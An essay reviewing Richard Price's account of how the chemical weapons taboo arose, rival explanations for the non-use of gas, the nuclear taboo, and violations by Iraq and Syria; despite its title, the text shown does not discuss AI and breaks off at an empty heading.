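# Richard Price's chemical weapons taboo and its use as a model for norms against dangerous AI

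## How poison gas came to be set apart: Price's argument

The chemical weapons taboo is the widely shared conviction that using poison gas in war is shameful, whatever the military case for it. Richard Price, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, traced its origins in a 1995 article, *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, and a book, *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). People who want to limit autonomous weapons or advanced AI often point to gas as proof that states can renounce a useful technology. Whether the precedent helps them depends on how the taboo came about, and Price argues that it arose partly by accident.

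New weapons usually shock people at first and then become ordinary. In an interview for *The Thin Red Line*, from the history programme BackStory, Price said that the crossbow, early firearms and the submarine all met with moral outrage when they appeared. Armies and publics got used to these weapons, and to the bomber as well. Price wanted to know why they never got used to gas.

A chemical weapon harms through its toxicity, not through blast or fragments. Chlorine and phosgene attack the lungs, mustard gas causes blisters, and nerve agents such as sarin stop the body from controlling its muscles. Large-scale use began in April 1915 near Ypres in Belgium, where German troops opened cylinders of chlorine upwind of the Allied trenches. Both sides were soon firing gas shells. British official figures list 180,983 soldiers gassed, of whom 6,062 died. The historian Jean Pascal Zanders, whose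 archival study *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) is relevant to much of Price's account, adds that declassified papers later showed that the count omitted whole categories of casualties.

The ban today rests on two treaties. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but leaves states free to make and keep them. As Zanders explains, it works like a contract that binds the parties only towards one another, and many governments attached reservations that release them if an enemy uses gas first. In practice, those governments promised only not to be the first to use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which states began signing in 1993, bans the development, production and possession of chemical weapons as well as their use.

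### What a genealogist looks for

Price is a constructivist, an international relations scholar who believes that shared meanings and identities help shape what states want. Rationalists take those wants as given and explain restraint by what states expect to gain or lose. For constructivists, a norm is a shared understanding of how a given kind of actor ought to behave. A taboo is a strong norm against doing something, which people consider shameful or unthinkable to break and not only against their interests.

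Price's method is genealogy, which he takes from Friedrich Nietzsche and Michel Foucault. A genealogist traces how a moral rule arose through accident, argument and power, without assuming that the purpose it serves now explains why it began. In a note to *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, Price quotes the biologist Stephen Jay Gould on this point: "current utility may not be equated with historical origin."

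Price asks how people came to put death by gas in a separate category from death by shrapnel or fire, whereas a cost-benefit historian asks whether gas worked and whether the enemy could reply in kind. Price's question matters because that separation helped determine the consequences of using gas. He therefore reads treaty debates, Senate speeches, propaganda and war novels for attempts to move the line between gas and other weapons, and for who gains from where it lies. He also treats violations differently. Following the political scientists Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie, he argues that a norm can remain in force after it is broken, depending on how the violator justifies itself and how everyone else responds.

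In *The World's Red Line*, a 2013 essay that reprints parts of the book, Price lists the usual explanations for why gas is rarely used and calls them too easy: that people have an inborn horror of it, that armies find it useless, and that they fear retaliation. Barry Kellman, reviewing the book in the *American Journal of International Law*, thought Price had shown that chemical weapons do have "militarily useful capabilities." Price instead explains the rarity of gas by a chain of events, most of which could have gone otherwise.

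### From The Hague to Geneva

Price's account begins at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference, where twenty-six states tried and failed to limit armaments but issued three declarations on new weapons. In one, the signatories renounced projectiles whose object was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases." No army had such a shell. Price told BackStory that the ban was "almost a throwaway" because the delegates wanted something to show for the conference and gave up nothing by agreeing to it.

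That description fits the signatories better than the conference as a whole. Zanders finds that the delegates debated the gas declaration at length. The American naval delegate, Alfred Mahan, objected that an untested weapon might prove decisive without causing needless suffering. The United States refused to sign, and Britain followed because the text now lacked consensus. In the notes to his 1995 article, Price cites a member of the American commission who reported "a certain disposition" among the others to "attach odium" to the American position. This points to more than indifference, since those who would not renounce gas already faced some stigma sixteen years before Ypres.

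The declaration did not stop gas warfare, and the Germans could point out that it covered projectiles, not cylinders. Still, the belligerents accused each other of breaking it. The director of the French chemical services maintained in 1919 that France had held back its more toxic shells until the Germans fired something comparable, though Price warns that such post-war testimony needs caution. He puts more weight on how the declaration changed the argument over gas. People condemned other weapons for particular uses, such as attacks on civilians or shipwrecked sailors, but they argued over gas even when armies used it against front-line soldiers. Price attributes this largely to the existing law.

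None of this made a lasting ban likely in 1918. By then, as Zanders describes it, gas was one nuisance among many for men at the front, along with rain, rats and shelling, and commanders in the field could order its use themselves. *Norms and Deterrence*, a chapter Price wrote with the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, argues that the chemical industry and the army gas services inadvertently revived the demand for a ban by frightening the public. Chemical firms in the United States and Britain wanted protective tariffs, and the gas services wanted to survive peacetime cuts, so both advertised the terrors of the next war. In March 1921 the *New York Times*, relying on reports from the US Chemical Warfare Service, ran a headline about a weapon of which "3 Drops of Poison Kill Any One They Touch." Opponents of gas were telling the same story, so nobody contradicted it. The lobby wanted the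 public to support stockpiling gas, but the public wanted it banned. In December 1926 the president of the American Chemical Society complained that hysteria and propaganda had caused the feeling against gas.

Price and Tannenwald say that without this campaign a ban might never have reached the diplomatic agenda. That is hard to establish, since Zanders describes other sources of the same fear. They include the air-power theorists Giulio Douhet and Billy Mitchell, who wanted to drop gas from aircraft, and Lord Robert Cecil, who warned the League of Nations about the danger. The lobby surely added to the alarm, but there would have been some without it.

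The best evidence for contingency comes from the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. A subcommittee of experts from the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan reported on 6 January 1922 that nobody could ban gas. They argued that research was impossible to supervise, that several of the gases had growing peacetime uses, and that no nation would dare to rely on a promise that an unscrupulous enemy might break. They also argued that high explosives gave off similar fumes, so troops in the first battle would find men dead of gas and suspect a breach even if there had been none. The experts recommended forbidding the use of gas against cities and other large bodies of noncombatants, as with high explosives, but permitting it against armed forces.

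Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, was in the chair and overrode them. He read out a different report, from an advisory committee the President had chosen to represent prominent American organizations, which called for abolishing chemical warfare "as abhorrent to civilization." The American delegate Elihu Root then offered a draft that described gas as condemned by civilized opinion and already prohibited by treaties. The other powers accepted it with small changes. According to Price and Tannenwald, Hughes was ready to settle for the same limits that applied to other weapons if he met stiff resistance. He did not, because the delegates thought they were repeating old promises and the text left them free to keep preparing for gas war. France then refused to ratify the treaty because of its rules on submarines, so it never came into force.

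Its gas clause was nonetheless reused in a later agreement. In 1925 a Geneva conference on the arms trade considered an American proposal to ban gas exports. States without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them unable to retaliate against states that had one. The delegates instead drew up a separate protocol on the use of gas, based on the Washington clause, and Poland secured the addition of bacteriological warfare. The preamble describes gas as "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilised world," and under the operative text states "accept this prohibition," as though one already existed.

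Price is most interested in how each prohibition drew its authority from the one before, going back to a first promise that few had valued. Delegates at Geneva borrowed from Washington, delegates at Washington cited the Versailles Treaty and The Hague, and the Versailles Treaty had itself cited earlier bans when it forbade gas to Germany.

Zanders's archival work complicates the last step of Price's argument. The Geneva delegates asked whether a worldwide ban on gas already existed, since it seemed odd to regulate trade in a lawful weapon, and they concluded that none did. Versailles bound Germany, and the Washington treaty was not in force. So the delegates knew they were making a new rule, even though the language they adopted presented it as an old one. Price is still right about the wording, but his claim that the delegates believed they were only reaffirming a norm seems better supported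 for Washington than for Geneva.

### The case for humane gas

For a generation people argued openly that gas was kinder than the alternatives. Mahan hinted at this in 1899. In 1915 the Germans defended their chlorine as no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with howitzers. After the war, advocates of gas could point out that only about 3 per cent of Britain's recorded gas casualties had died. The American Legion, the veterans' organization, declared in 1926 that gas was "one of the most humane weapons of warfare." When the US Senate debated the Geneva Protocol that year, Senator David Reed complained that it would forbid Americans to use gas against "the next savage race" they fought. He said they would have to bayonet and machine-gun an enemy whom they could otherwise have blinded "for an hour or so" and disarmed. The Senate did not approve the Protocol, and the United States joined only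 in 1975.

Price and Tannenwald compare these speeches with what governments said later. Italy, which used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, did not claim that it was merciful, and neither did Iraq in the 1980s, which long denied using gas and then pleaded self-defence. Price and Tannenwald take the absence of this claim as a sign that the taboo had hardened, because officials still broke the rule but no longer disputed the idea behind it, that gas is an especially odious way to kill.

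Silence of this kind shows what a government thinks it can say in public, not necessarily what its members believe. In a note to the 1995 article, Price records that some people in developing countries held privately that death by gas was no worse than death by bullet or flame. Price (2013) took much the same view in a blog post on Syria, writing that he does not think chemical weapons are necessarily more horrible than others. He added that the taboo has had a drawback, since singling out gas helped to make "conventional" arms look normal. On his account, the argument about cruelty lapsed without anyone winning it.

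The argument may have lapsed partly because so few people had experienced gas. In *The World's Red Line*, Price observes that civilians never had to live with gas raids as they did with bombing, so gas never became familiar in the way other weapons do. The Second World War mattered most because even Hitler had not used gas on the battlefield, and later politicians took this as proof of how bad it must be without asking why he hadn't.

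### "Civilized" war and its outsiders

In Price's account, the ban on gas also separated states regarded as civilized from everyone else. The Hague Declaration bound its parties only in wars among themselves, and it stopped applying if a non-party joined the war. Joining such agreements was one way a state qualified as civilized. A government that gassed another civilized state put its own standing at risk, but people outside that group had no such protection. Zanders finds the same limit in the older rules on poison. European codes of war did not protect "infidels," and settlers in the Americas used strychnine against indigenous peoples well into the nineteenth century.

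Italy's war in Ethiopia is the main case. Price and Tannenwald quote the Italian contention that Ethiopia was "not worthy of the rank of a civilized nation." The 1995 article's source for Italian opinion is the newspaper *Giornale d'Italia*, as reported by the *New York Times* on 4 July 1935, three months before the invasion. The report is good evidence that Italians denied Ethiopia equal standing, but weaker evidence of how they later defended using gas.

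The US military denied that it could learn anything from gas used on an unprepared enemy in a colonial war. Governments ignored reports that Japan was using gas in China. Yet in 1936, after a mere rumour of gas in the Spanish Civil War, Britain sent diplomats to investigate and to warn that using gas, even in reprisal, would have grave consequences. A rationalist would answer that the Ethiopians and the Chinese could not retaliate, and that Britain was worried about its own cities. Both points are fair, and the pattern fits both this reading and Price's. But Price adds an explanation of why so many Europeans could watch gas used in Africa and still expect a war among themselves to follow different rules.

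Half a century later, Arab governments used Western language about chemical weapons to challenge the hierarchy. Western officials had been calling chemical weapons the poor man's atomic bomb and grouping them with nuclear arms as "weapons of mass destruction," a label they used in trying to keep both out of the Third World. Arab governments replied that if weapons of mass destruction were intolerable, so was Israel's undeclared nuclear arsenal, and that they would not give up chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear ones. Several of them opposed the CWC on these grounds. Price and Tannenwald compare the move to Foucault's remark that success in history goes to those who seize the rules and redirect them against their makers.

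They also see it as a sign that the taboo is strong, because the Arab argument works only if gas really is unacceptable. This reasoning holds less well for possession than for use, since, as they concede, a government that likens its gas to a nuclear deterrent has a reason to keep it. The bid for equal status eventually failed. In 2013, Price wrote that only six states remained outside the CWC and that chemical weapons had come to mark a state as a pariah.

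### Was gas bound to be hated?

Price's argument would matter less if people were going to loathe gas anyway. The political scientist Michael Mandelbaum suggested in 1981 that an inbred aversion to toxic substances would have helped our ancestors survive, and that it might have put them off using poison as a weapon. Price replied in the book that, by this logic, we should also have a genetic aversion to sharp steel, napalm, bullets and shrapnel.

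Leonard Cole, a political scientist at Rutgers University, identified a flaw in this quick answer in *The Poison Weapons Taboo* (1998), drawing on experiments about phobias. Researchers gave people electric shocks while showing them slides. Fear of snakes and spiders persisted after the shocks stopped, but fear of guns and electric outlets did not. Monkeys raised in laboratories learned to fear toy snakes, but not toy rabbits, from films of other monkeys reacting with fear. If evolution prepared us to fear some dangers and not others, we can't draw conclusions about our fear of poison from our composure about steel.

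But Cole's evidence concerns snakes, so it is weak support for a claim about mustard gas. He calls the idea of an innate repugnance "only suggestive" and thinks that biology and culture both played a part. Mandelbaum's theory has a worse problem, because an unchanging instinct cannot explain why opinions changed so fast. An inborn aversion should have been as strong in 1918, when soldiers were treating gas as routine, and in January 1922, when experts from five countries proposed to legalize it, as it was at Geneva in 1925.

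The older norm against poison is a more serious rival explanation because it has its own history. Grotius condemned poison in the seventeenth century, the US Army's field code forbade it in 1863, and the delegates at The Hague outlawed it in land warfare in 1899 without discussion. Moon (2008), in *The development of the norm against the use of poison*, argues that the norm against chemical and biological weapons grew out of this prohibition and out of the treachery and invisibility that people associate with poisoners. On this view, the delegates adopted the Hague Declaration because they saw gas as a form of poison, not by chance.

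Price has two defences. The first is that the poison rule was political too. According to Cole, Price's book explains the rule by the wish of those in authority to keep "an indefensible weapon" out of the contest for power, since poison let the weak kill the strong and a king had no good defence against it. Zanders lends this some support, noting that many of the ancient bans protected rulers and senior officers from assassination. The second defence is that people in 1899 did not regard gas as poison. Zanders supports this too. By the late nineteenth century "poison" suggested something natural and primitive, while "asphyxiating gases" were products of modern industry. The delegates who passed the poison article without discussion also argued about gas, and they would not have needed a declaration on it if the old rule had plainly covered it.

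The association returned, however, and opponents of gas used it. The American advisory committee at Washington classed gas with "poisoning wells," and Root cited the Hague rule on poison along with the one on gas.

The history of aircraft suggests that an early ban on an undeveloped weapon was not enough by itself to create a taboo. The Hague delegates of 1899 also renounced dropping explosives from balloons, at a time when hardly anyone could do it. At Washington the subcommittee on aircraft reported that limits were impracticable, much as the one on gas did, but nobody overruled the aircraft report, and bombing became normal. The balloon declaration ran for only five years, while the one on gas had no expiry date. Gas also resembled something that soldiers had long thought dishonourable, and the bomber did not. Price argues persuasively that nothing in the chemistry guaranteed the outcome,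 and the experts' memorandum of January 1922 shows how near it came to going the other way. But he does not show that the same luck would have stigmatized just any weapon.

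## Why gas was rarely used: taboo, deterrence, usefulness or military culture

Price's history explains how gas got its bad reputation, but armies might have avoided it for reasons that had little to do with that reputation. Scholars debate this mainly in relation to the Second World War. The major powers all had stocks of gas, and the British government issued masks to civilians because it feared gas raids. Yet Germany and the Western Allies never used gas against each other in battle, although both sides burned cities and sank merchant ships without warning. Japan did use gas in China, and the Germans murdered people with it in their camps.

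As Price and Tannenwald note, historians usually credit a combination of causes, namely that each side threatened to answer gas with gas, governments and the public abhorred it, and the armed forces were not prepared to use it. The dispute is over whether abhorrence prevented any use of gas that fear of retaliation and lack of preparation would not have prevented alone.

### Restraint without fear of retaliation

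Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening harm that the other side will not accept. If Britain and Germany each expected the other to answer a gas attack in kind, neither needed a moral objection to hold back. Price and Tannenwald accept that deterrence sometimes prevented the use of gas, but they point out that armies also refrained when the enemy could not retaliate with it. Their examples include the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam, the Soviet war in Afghanistan and the American campaign against Japan in the Pacific.

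Some of these cases are weaker than they look. American forces used tear gas and herbicides on an enormous scale in Vietnam, and Soviet forces may have used lethal gas against Afghan civilians. Japan had its own gas, so the Americans faced some threat of retaliation, though Japan could hardly have gassed American cities. Korea is a stronger case, but the Soviet Union backed North Korea.

Price and Tannenwald also ask why fear of retaliation restrained the use of gas but not fire-bombing or attacks on civilian shipping. Britain and Germany bombed cities even though both could expect to suffer for it. Gas was also the easiest of the new weapons to defend against. Price and Tannenwald think that if governments dreaded gas more than incendiaries, it was because two decades of treaties and alarm had marked its use as unacceptable. On this view, the fear of retaliation was real, but the taboo helped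 produce it.

They conclude that the taboo was a necessary condition of non-use, though not the only cause. They refuse to say how much of the restraint was due to the norm, because they don't think its effect can be separated from that of other factors. A shortage of trained gas troops, for instance, mattered partly because governments already saw gas as something they ought not to need.

This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since a defender can say that almost any rival cause is really the taboo at work. Price and Tannenwald also concede that they studied two weapons that became taboo and none that did not, though they do mention the machine gun. Both sides in the First World War would have gained by keeping it out of the trenches, but nobody arranged this. A prohibition therefore does not arise just because it would benefit everyone, which is a fair point against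 explaining the gas taboo by its benefits.

### The nuclear taboo

Tannenwald's research is on the nuclear taboo, the norm against the first use of nuclear weapons. For about ten years after 1945, the United States had a near-monopoly on these weapons, and retaliation was not its main worry. Yet it did not use them in the crises it faced in those years over Berlin, Korea, the besieged French at Dien Bien Phu in Indochina, or the islands of Quemoy and Matsu off the Chinese coast.

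President Dwight Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, took office in 1953 wanting to make small nuclear weapons as usable as any others. According to Price and Tannenwald, their discussions that spring about ending the Korean War suggest that they worried more about hostile public opinion than about any material obstacle. In October Dulles said that they must somehow "remove the taboo" from these weapons. This is good evidence that the restraint existed, because Dulles resented it and had no reason to invent it. During another crisis in 1958, over Quemoy and Matsu, State Department officials who thought Dulles too keen on using nuclear weapons estimated how many civilians they would kill on the islands. There is some reason to think the estimates made him less keen.

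Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) describes how the stigma came to cover nuclear weapons of every size, including battlefield uses that some American officials had once thought plausible. It even covered peaceful explosions. The economist Thomas Schelling recalled that when someone proposed in the 1970s to generate electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns, arms controllers and energy analysts dismissed the idea without argument. The taboo did not stop leaders from making threats, however. Burr and Kimball's *Seven decades after Hiroshima, is there still a nuclear taboo?* (2015) finds cases where constraints against first use held American leaders back, but also many examples of "risky nuclear bluster."

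The chemical and nuclear norms developed in opposite ways. Diplomats banned chemical weapons in international law before anyone had modern ones, and the norm then spread from international agreements into national policies. The nuclear norm came after the United States had destroyed two cities with atomic bombs, in bombings that had wide public support at home. It developed as one American president after another declined to use the bomb again, then spread abroad, and governments wrote it into arms control agreements only later. Chance also played a part. Price and Tannenwald suggest that things might have gone differently if Eisenhower had been president before Harry Truman, who put the bomb under civilian control and treated it as different from other weapons.

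When Price and Tannenwald wrote in 1996, no treaty specifically outlawed using nuclear weapons, yet they judged the nuclear taboo to be probably stronger than the chemical one. A treaty adopted in 2017 does outlaw their use, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Early law may have been vital to the taboo on gas, but a strong norm can evidently develop without it. The comparison is limited because people have reasons to be cautious with a hydrogen bomb that don't apply to a mustard gas shell.

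A taboo can also make other kinds of destruction easier to accept, which Price and Tannenwald call its "permissive effects." In the 1991 Gulf War, American officials said they could do as much damage with conventional weapons as with nuclear ones, without the moral objections. No taboo covered the coalition's fuel-air explosives, which military officials compared to a small nuclear blast, or its attacks on Iraq's electricity and water systems. The attacks wrecked those systems, and vast numbers of civilians died from disease and from the lack of food, water and medical care.

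### Military culture

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro doubted that the strength of a norm predicts what armies do. *Which Norms Matter?* (1997) compares three kinds of warfare that governments tried to restrict between the world wars: gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships, and the bombing of cities. Calling a norm strong because people obeyed it would be circular, so Legro proposed judging its strength separately, by its specificity (how clear the rule is), durability (how long and how well it has withstood challenge), and concordance (how widely governments accept it).

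The strength of a norm did not reliably predict restraint in the Second World War. A protocol of 1936, which Germany accepted, barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship before getting the people aboard to safety. A German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* on the day Britain entered the war, and within a year both countries were sinking ships without warning. No treaty in force protected cities from bombing in the same detail, yet Britain and Germany avoided deliberate attacks on each other's cities for months, and they did not use gas against each other at any point in the war.

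Legro found that organizational culture, a military's settled beliefs about the right way to fight, matched these outcomes better. Such beliefs affect what a service trains for and buys, and what its officers tell political leaders in a crisis. The German navy saw submarines as a way to cut off Britain's trade, and the Royal Air Force had built itself around the bomber. Gas had little place in the British or German army's idea of war, so leaders who considered using it found few people ready to use it.

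Price and Tannenwald had already answered an earlier version of this argument, which Legro made in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995). They reply that armies often resist new weapons but rarely avoid using them altogether. They think the stigma turned this ordinary resistance into complete non-use by keeping gas from becoming a standard weapon in the years when armies might have got used to it.

Gas had been routine in 1918, but by 1939 armies had not made it part of their normal way of fighting. This timing fits their reply, but it also fits an army that disliked static warfare and dropped the tools of it once the war was over. The submarine also had a terrible reputation after 1918, yet the German navy still prepared to use it against merchant ships. Price could reply that submarines, unlike gas, had accepted uses in war, so a navy could build them for those and break the rules later. This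 would save part of his argument, but he would also be accepting what Legro's comparison suggests, that a stigma changes military habits only under certain conditions.

### Whether gas was worth using

The historian Bret Devereaux (2020), in *Why Don’t We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, rejects both the moral and deterrence explanations. He argues that the best armies gave up gas because it does little for them. They rely on fast movement, cover and junior officers who can make their own decisions, which he calls the modern system, a term from the political scientist Stephen Biddle. Gas such as mustard lingers on ground that the attacker's own troops need to cross. Nerve agents such as sarin disperse faster but are expensive and hard to store.

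Protection is also cheap. Devereaux puts a modern American gas mask at about $270 and a protective suit at around $200, against roughly $700 for the soldier's rifle. A rich army can therefore reduce the effect of thousands of tons of gas for a few hundred dollars per soldier, but no suit will stop a one-ton bomb. To show how much gas a battle would take, he cites the 1995 attack in which a cult released about five litres of sarin in the crowded Tokyo subway, killing 12 people. Weaker armies still find gas useful because they lack better weapons and their enemies often lack masks. Iraq used it against Iranian infantry attacks in the 1980s after its own attempt at mobile war had failed.

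Devereaux's best evidence is which weapons large military powers have been willing to give up. The United States and Russia have stayed out of the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, yet both agreed to destroy their chemical stockpiles. He infers that governments ban only weapons they no longer need.

The Pacific war is hard to reconcile with the view that gas was rarely used because it was not useful. Japanese troops fought from caves and tunnels, where they could not easily escape gas, and the United States ran tests during the war to see how well it would work against them. Price and Tannenwald report that even the most cautious assessments found it would be effective. Some evaluators called it "the most promising of all weapons for overcoming cave defenses." Devereaux would answer that a modern army can beat a static one without gas, but his examples come from Iraq in 1991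 and later, when the Americans had precision weapons and lost few soldiers. In 1945 they cleared caves with flamethrowers and explosives and suffered heavy casualties.

His rule about bans also fits the 1990s better than the 1920s. The United States led the interwar effort to prohibit gas even though its navy's General Board recognized that the country would be giving up a material advantage. Gas's poor performance probably explains much of why the great powers could later agree to destroy their stocks, but it does not explain why they had accepted a ban when many experts still expected gas to be important in the next war.

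### Tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam

Susan Martin (2016), in *Norms, Military Utility, and the Use/Non-use of Weapons*, uses records of American decisions about Vietnam to test whether military usefulness or the taboo better explains when weapons are used. Between 1961 and 1971, aircraft sprayed almost 77 million litres of herbicide over about 2.6 million hectares there to remove cover and destroy crops. By mid-1969, American forces had also used about 13.7 million pounds of CS, a tear gas.

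Martin finds that officials overwhelmingly weighed the benefits of using these agents against the drawbacks, rather than asking whether a country like theirs should use them. In November 1961 the Defense Department told President John F. Kennedy that the problem was to weigh the effects within Vietnam against hostile reactions abroad. Secretary of State Dean Rusk expected a communist propaganda campaign about "germ warfare" but thought the military benefit outweighed it. Even Edward Murrow, the head of the US Information Agency, who objected to using food as a weapon, began his memo by granting that the United States had to use defoliants if they would decide the war.

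Officials weighed the norm against chemical weapons as a political risk, and they tried to reduce that risk. One advised colleagues to say "weed killers" instead of "chemical warfare." The Pacific command suggested that the South Vietnamese use CS on rioters first, so that their government could say it was not immoral to use against enemies what it used on its own people. Officials defended tear gas as a humane choice where civilians and fighters were mixed, but American troops soon used it to drive people out of shelters and to make conventional attacks more lethal.

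Martin concludes that military utility was decisive, and for these agents the evidence is strong. Evaluations never settled whether the herbicide programme worked, but it continued because commanders kept asking for it, which in effect left sceptics to prove that the agents were useless.

Still, the relabelling would have been pointless if nobody had objected to chemical weapons. It was also possible only because farmers and police forces already used similar products, and it would not have worked for a nerve agent such as sarin. After a study linked an ingredient of Agent Orange, the best-known herbicide, to birth defects in mice, the Pentagon restricted the herbicide's use in late 1969 and suspended it the following April, over the military's protests. By then the war was winding down and federal agencies were limiting the chemical at home, so the norm was not the only cause. But officials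 had justified the programme by saying that it did not harm people, and they found it hard to continue it once that was in doubt.

Martin also says that lethal gas and nuclear weapons went unused in Vietnam because they lacked military utility there, but leaves the detailed study of those decisions to later work. The article therefore shows how easily governments can work around the edge of a taboo, but it is much weaker evidence about core cases such as lethal gas.

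### When another value competes

In late May 1945 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, proposed using gas against the last pockets of Japanese resistance, arguing that it was no less humane than phosphorus and flamethrowers. Germany had surrendered, so Marshall no longer had to worry about German gas attacks on British cities. The political scientist Thomas Dolan (2013) uses the proposal in *Unthinkable and Tragic* to show how a taboo can stop restraining a person who believes in it.

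Dolan draws on psychological research about values that people refuse to trade. Most people are offended when asked to trade such a value for money or convenience, but they will consider giving one up when two of these values conflict, as when doctors can save only one of two patients. Marshall had a duty to spare American soldiers' lives, and with an invasion of Japan ahead, that duty conflicted with the norm against gas. Dolan suggests that whether a state then breaks its taboo may depend on how many other leaders, and how much of society, see the same conflict. The United States did not adopt Marshall's proposal, and Japan surrendered in August before any invasion.

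Survey experiments on nuclear weapons have found that ordinary Americans make similar trades fairly readily. For *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a sample of the public to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on an al-Qaeda laboratory that was building a nuclear bomb. The two strikes would kill similar numbers of civilians, and the researchers varied only the chance of success. When both had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the laboratory, about 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. That share rose to about 39 per cent when the conventional strike's chance was 70 per cent, and to about 51 per cent when it was 45 per cent.

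*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) used a scenario with higher stakes. Respondents imagined a war in which the United States could either invade Iran, losing 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, killing 100,000 civilians to force a surrender. About 56 per cent preferred the bomb. When the expected death toll was two million, about 48 per cent still did. Another group read about a conventional air attack that would also kill 100,000 civilians, and about 67 per cent preferred that to invading. The small but real gap between 67 and 56 per cent roughly measures how much people minded the weapon itself, apart from the deaths.

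Later experiments gave mixed results. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino, in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), found considerable willingness to use nuclear weapons among people in Britain, France and Israel as well as the United States. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells, in *Still Taboo?* (2021), found that Americans became less willing to use them after reading vivid details of what a nuclear attack does to people.

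These results count against the idea that most of the public finds nuclear use unthinkable. They are weaker evidence against Price and Tannenwald, who described both taboos as "contested norms-in-process" and never claimed that the taboos settled every decision. Survey respondents also aren't responsible for the outcome and have no allies or advisers to persuade. But Eisenhower and Dulles held back partly because they expected a public outcry, and a president today who read these surveys and expected public approval would no longer have that reason to hold back.

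### Evidence that would separate the accounts

In most cases where gas was not used, the taboo is only one possible explanation, because the enemy could retaliate, the army was unprepared, or gas would not have helped much. A better test would need a government with gas ready to use, a military keen to use it, a target against which it clearly worked, and an enemy unable to retaliate. If governments regularly refused to use gas in those conditions, deterrence, uselessness and military culture could not explain why, whereas regular use would mean the taboo had very little effect.

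The Pacific in the summer of 1945 comes closest to separating the taboo from the other explanations. Tests of gas had gone well, the US Army's most senior officer favoured using it, and Japan could do little to retaliate against the United States. But the war ended before the invasion that would have put the most pressure on American leaders, so nobody knows whether they would have kept refusing to use gas.

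Official records can help where such cases are missing. A file with no mention of lethal gas proves little, since officials may have considered gas unthinkable or merely useless. A record would be more telling if it showed that staff had judged gas effective and that their superiors had rejected it without asking about retaliation or public opinion. Future events could also disprove Devereaux's account. He predicts that chemical warfare would come "screaming back" if someone invented an agent that defeated modern masks and suits. If the major powers had such an agent and still didn't use it against enemies who had nothing comparable, his explanation would be wrong.

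## What happened when the ban was broken

Governments have broken the ban on gas several times since 1980. If Price is right that a norm can survive being broken, counting attacks does not show whether the taboo has weakened. A government that gets away with using gas may persuade others that the rule no longer counts, but the rule may grow stronger if the government has to lie about the attack and suffers consequences for it. The useful questions about each case are whether the government denied using gas or defended it, who established its guilt, what consequences it faced, and whether the attacks stopped.

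### Iraq in the 1980s

Iraqi forces began using gas extensively against Iran in 1983. The Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise) of Chemical Weapons* (2018) lists mustard gas and the nerve agents tabun, sarin and VX as the chemicals used, and gives Iran's figure of 60,000 soldiers treated for exposure. In 1988 Iraqi forces also gassed Halabja, a Kurdish city in Iraq, killing up to 5,000 people.

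For years Iraq denied using gas, and then it pleaded self-defence. UN experts who examined Iranian casualties in 1984 found mustard gas and tabun, and in 1986 the Security Council blamed Iraqi forces by name, but it imposed no sanctions. The United States was hostile to Iran and criticized Iraq only mildly. After the gas attack on Halabja, officials in the Reagan administration speculated in public that Iran might have been responsible. Iraq went on using gas until the war with Iran ended.

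By these measures the norm did badly, yet within five years governments had agreed on a much stronger ban, the CWC. Price thinks the weak reaction followed an older habit of tolerating the use of gas outside the industrialized world, and that the CWC was the international response to Iraq's attacks. The Carnegie Council essay gives more credit to the end of the Cold War and to talks between the superpowers during the 1980s. Iraq's attacks probably made a treaty more urgent, but they seem unlikely to have produced one while the United States and the Soviet Union were still building up their stocks.

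### Syria under Assad

In August 2013, during the Syrian civil war, a sarin attack killed more than 1,000 people, mostly civilians, in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. UN inspectors confirmed that sarin had been used but had no mandate to say who had used it. Western governments blamed President Bashar al-Assad, who denied it. President Barack Obama, who had earlier called chemical weapons a "red line", threatened air strikes but dropped the threat when Russia brokered a deal for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the CWC, reports that the treaty entered into force for Syria on 14 October 2013 (OPCW 2025).

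This looked like a major concession, because Syria had regarded its chemical weapons as a deterrent against Israel. But Assad's government did not declare everything, and its forces kept carrying out chemical attacks. They dropped barrel bombs filled with chlorine, which any country may keep for industry but may not use as a weapon. A sarin attack in Idlib province in 2017 killed 83 people, and a gas attack on Douma the next year killed dozens more. The UK government (2024) counted at least nine sarin and chlorine attacks by Assad's forces over ten years, while the Carnegie Council essay cites estimates of at least 50. The lower number appears to cover only attacks that international investigators had attributed to the government.

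Russia, Assad's ally, made that work difficult in 2017 by vetoing the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW investigation that had blamed Syrian forces for several attacks. The CWC's members got around the veto in June 2018 by voting to let the OPCW itself identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. Its investigators need "reasonable grounds" to assign blame, a lower standard than a criminal court's. They have blamed the government, but they also attributed a 2015 attack in Marea to Islamic State, according to the OPCW's *Speech at the 26th Chemical Weapons Demilitarisation Conference (CWD)* (2024).

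The penalties were inconsistent. The United States bombed a Syrian air base in 2017 and struck again with Britain and France in 2018. On 21 April 2021, the CWC's members suspended Syria's rights in the organization, including its vote. Investigators were still examining an alleged attack from May 2019, but the worst gas attacks had ended by 2021, so the suspension punished Assad for past attacks and probably prevented few new ones. Syria and Russia continued to deny the allegations.

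### Syria after Assad

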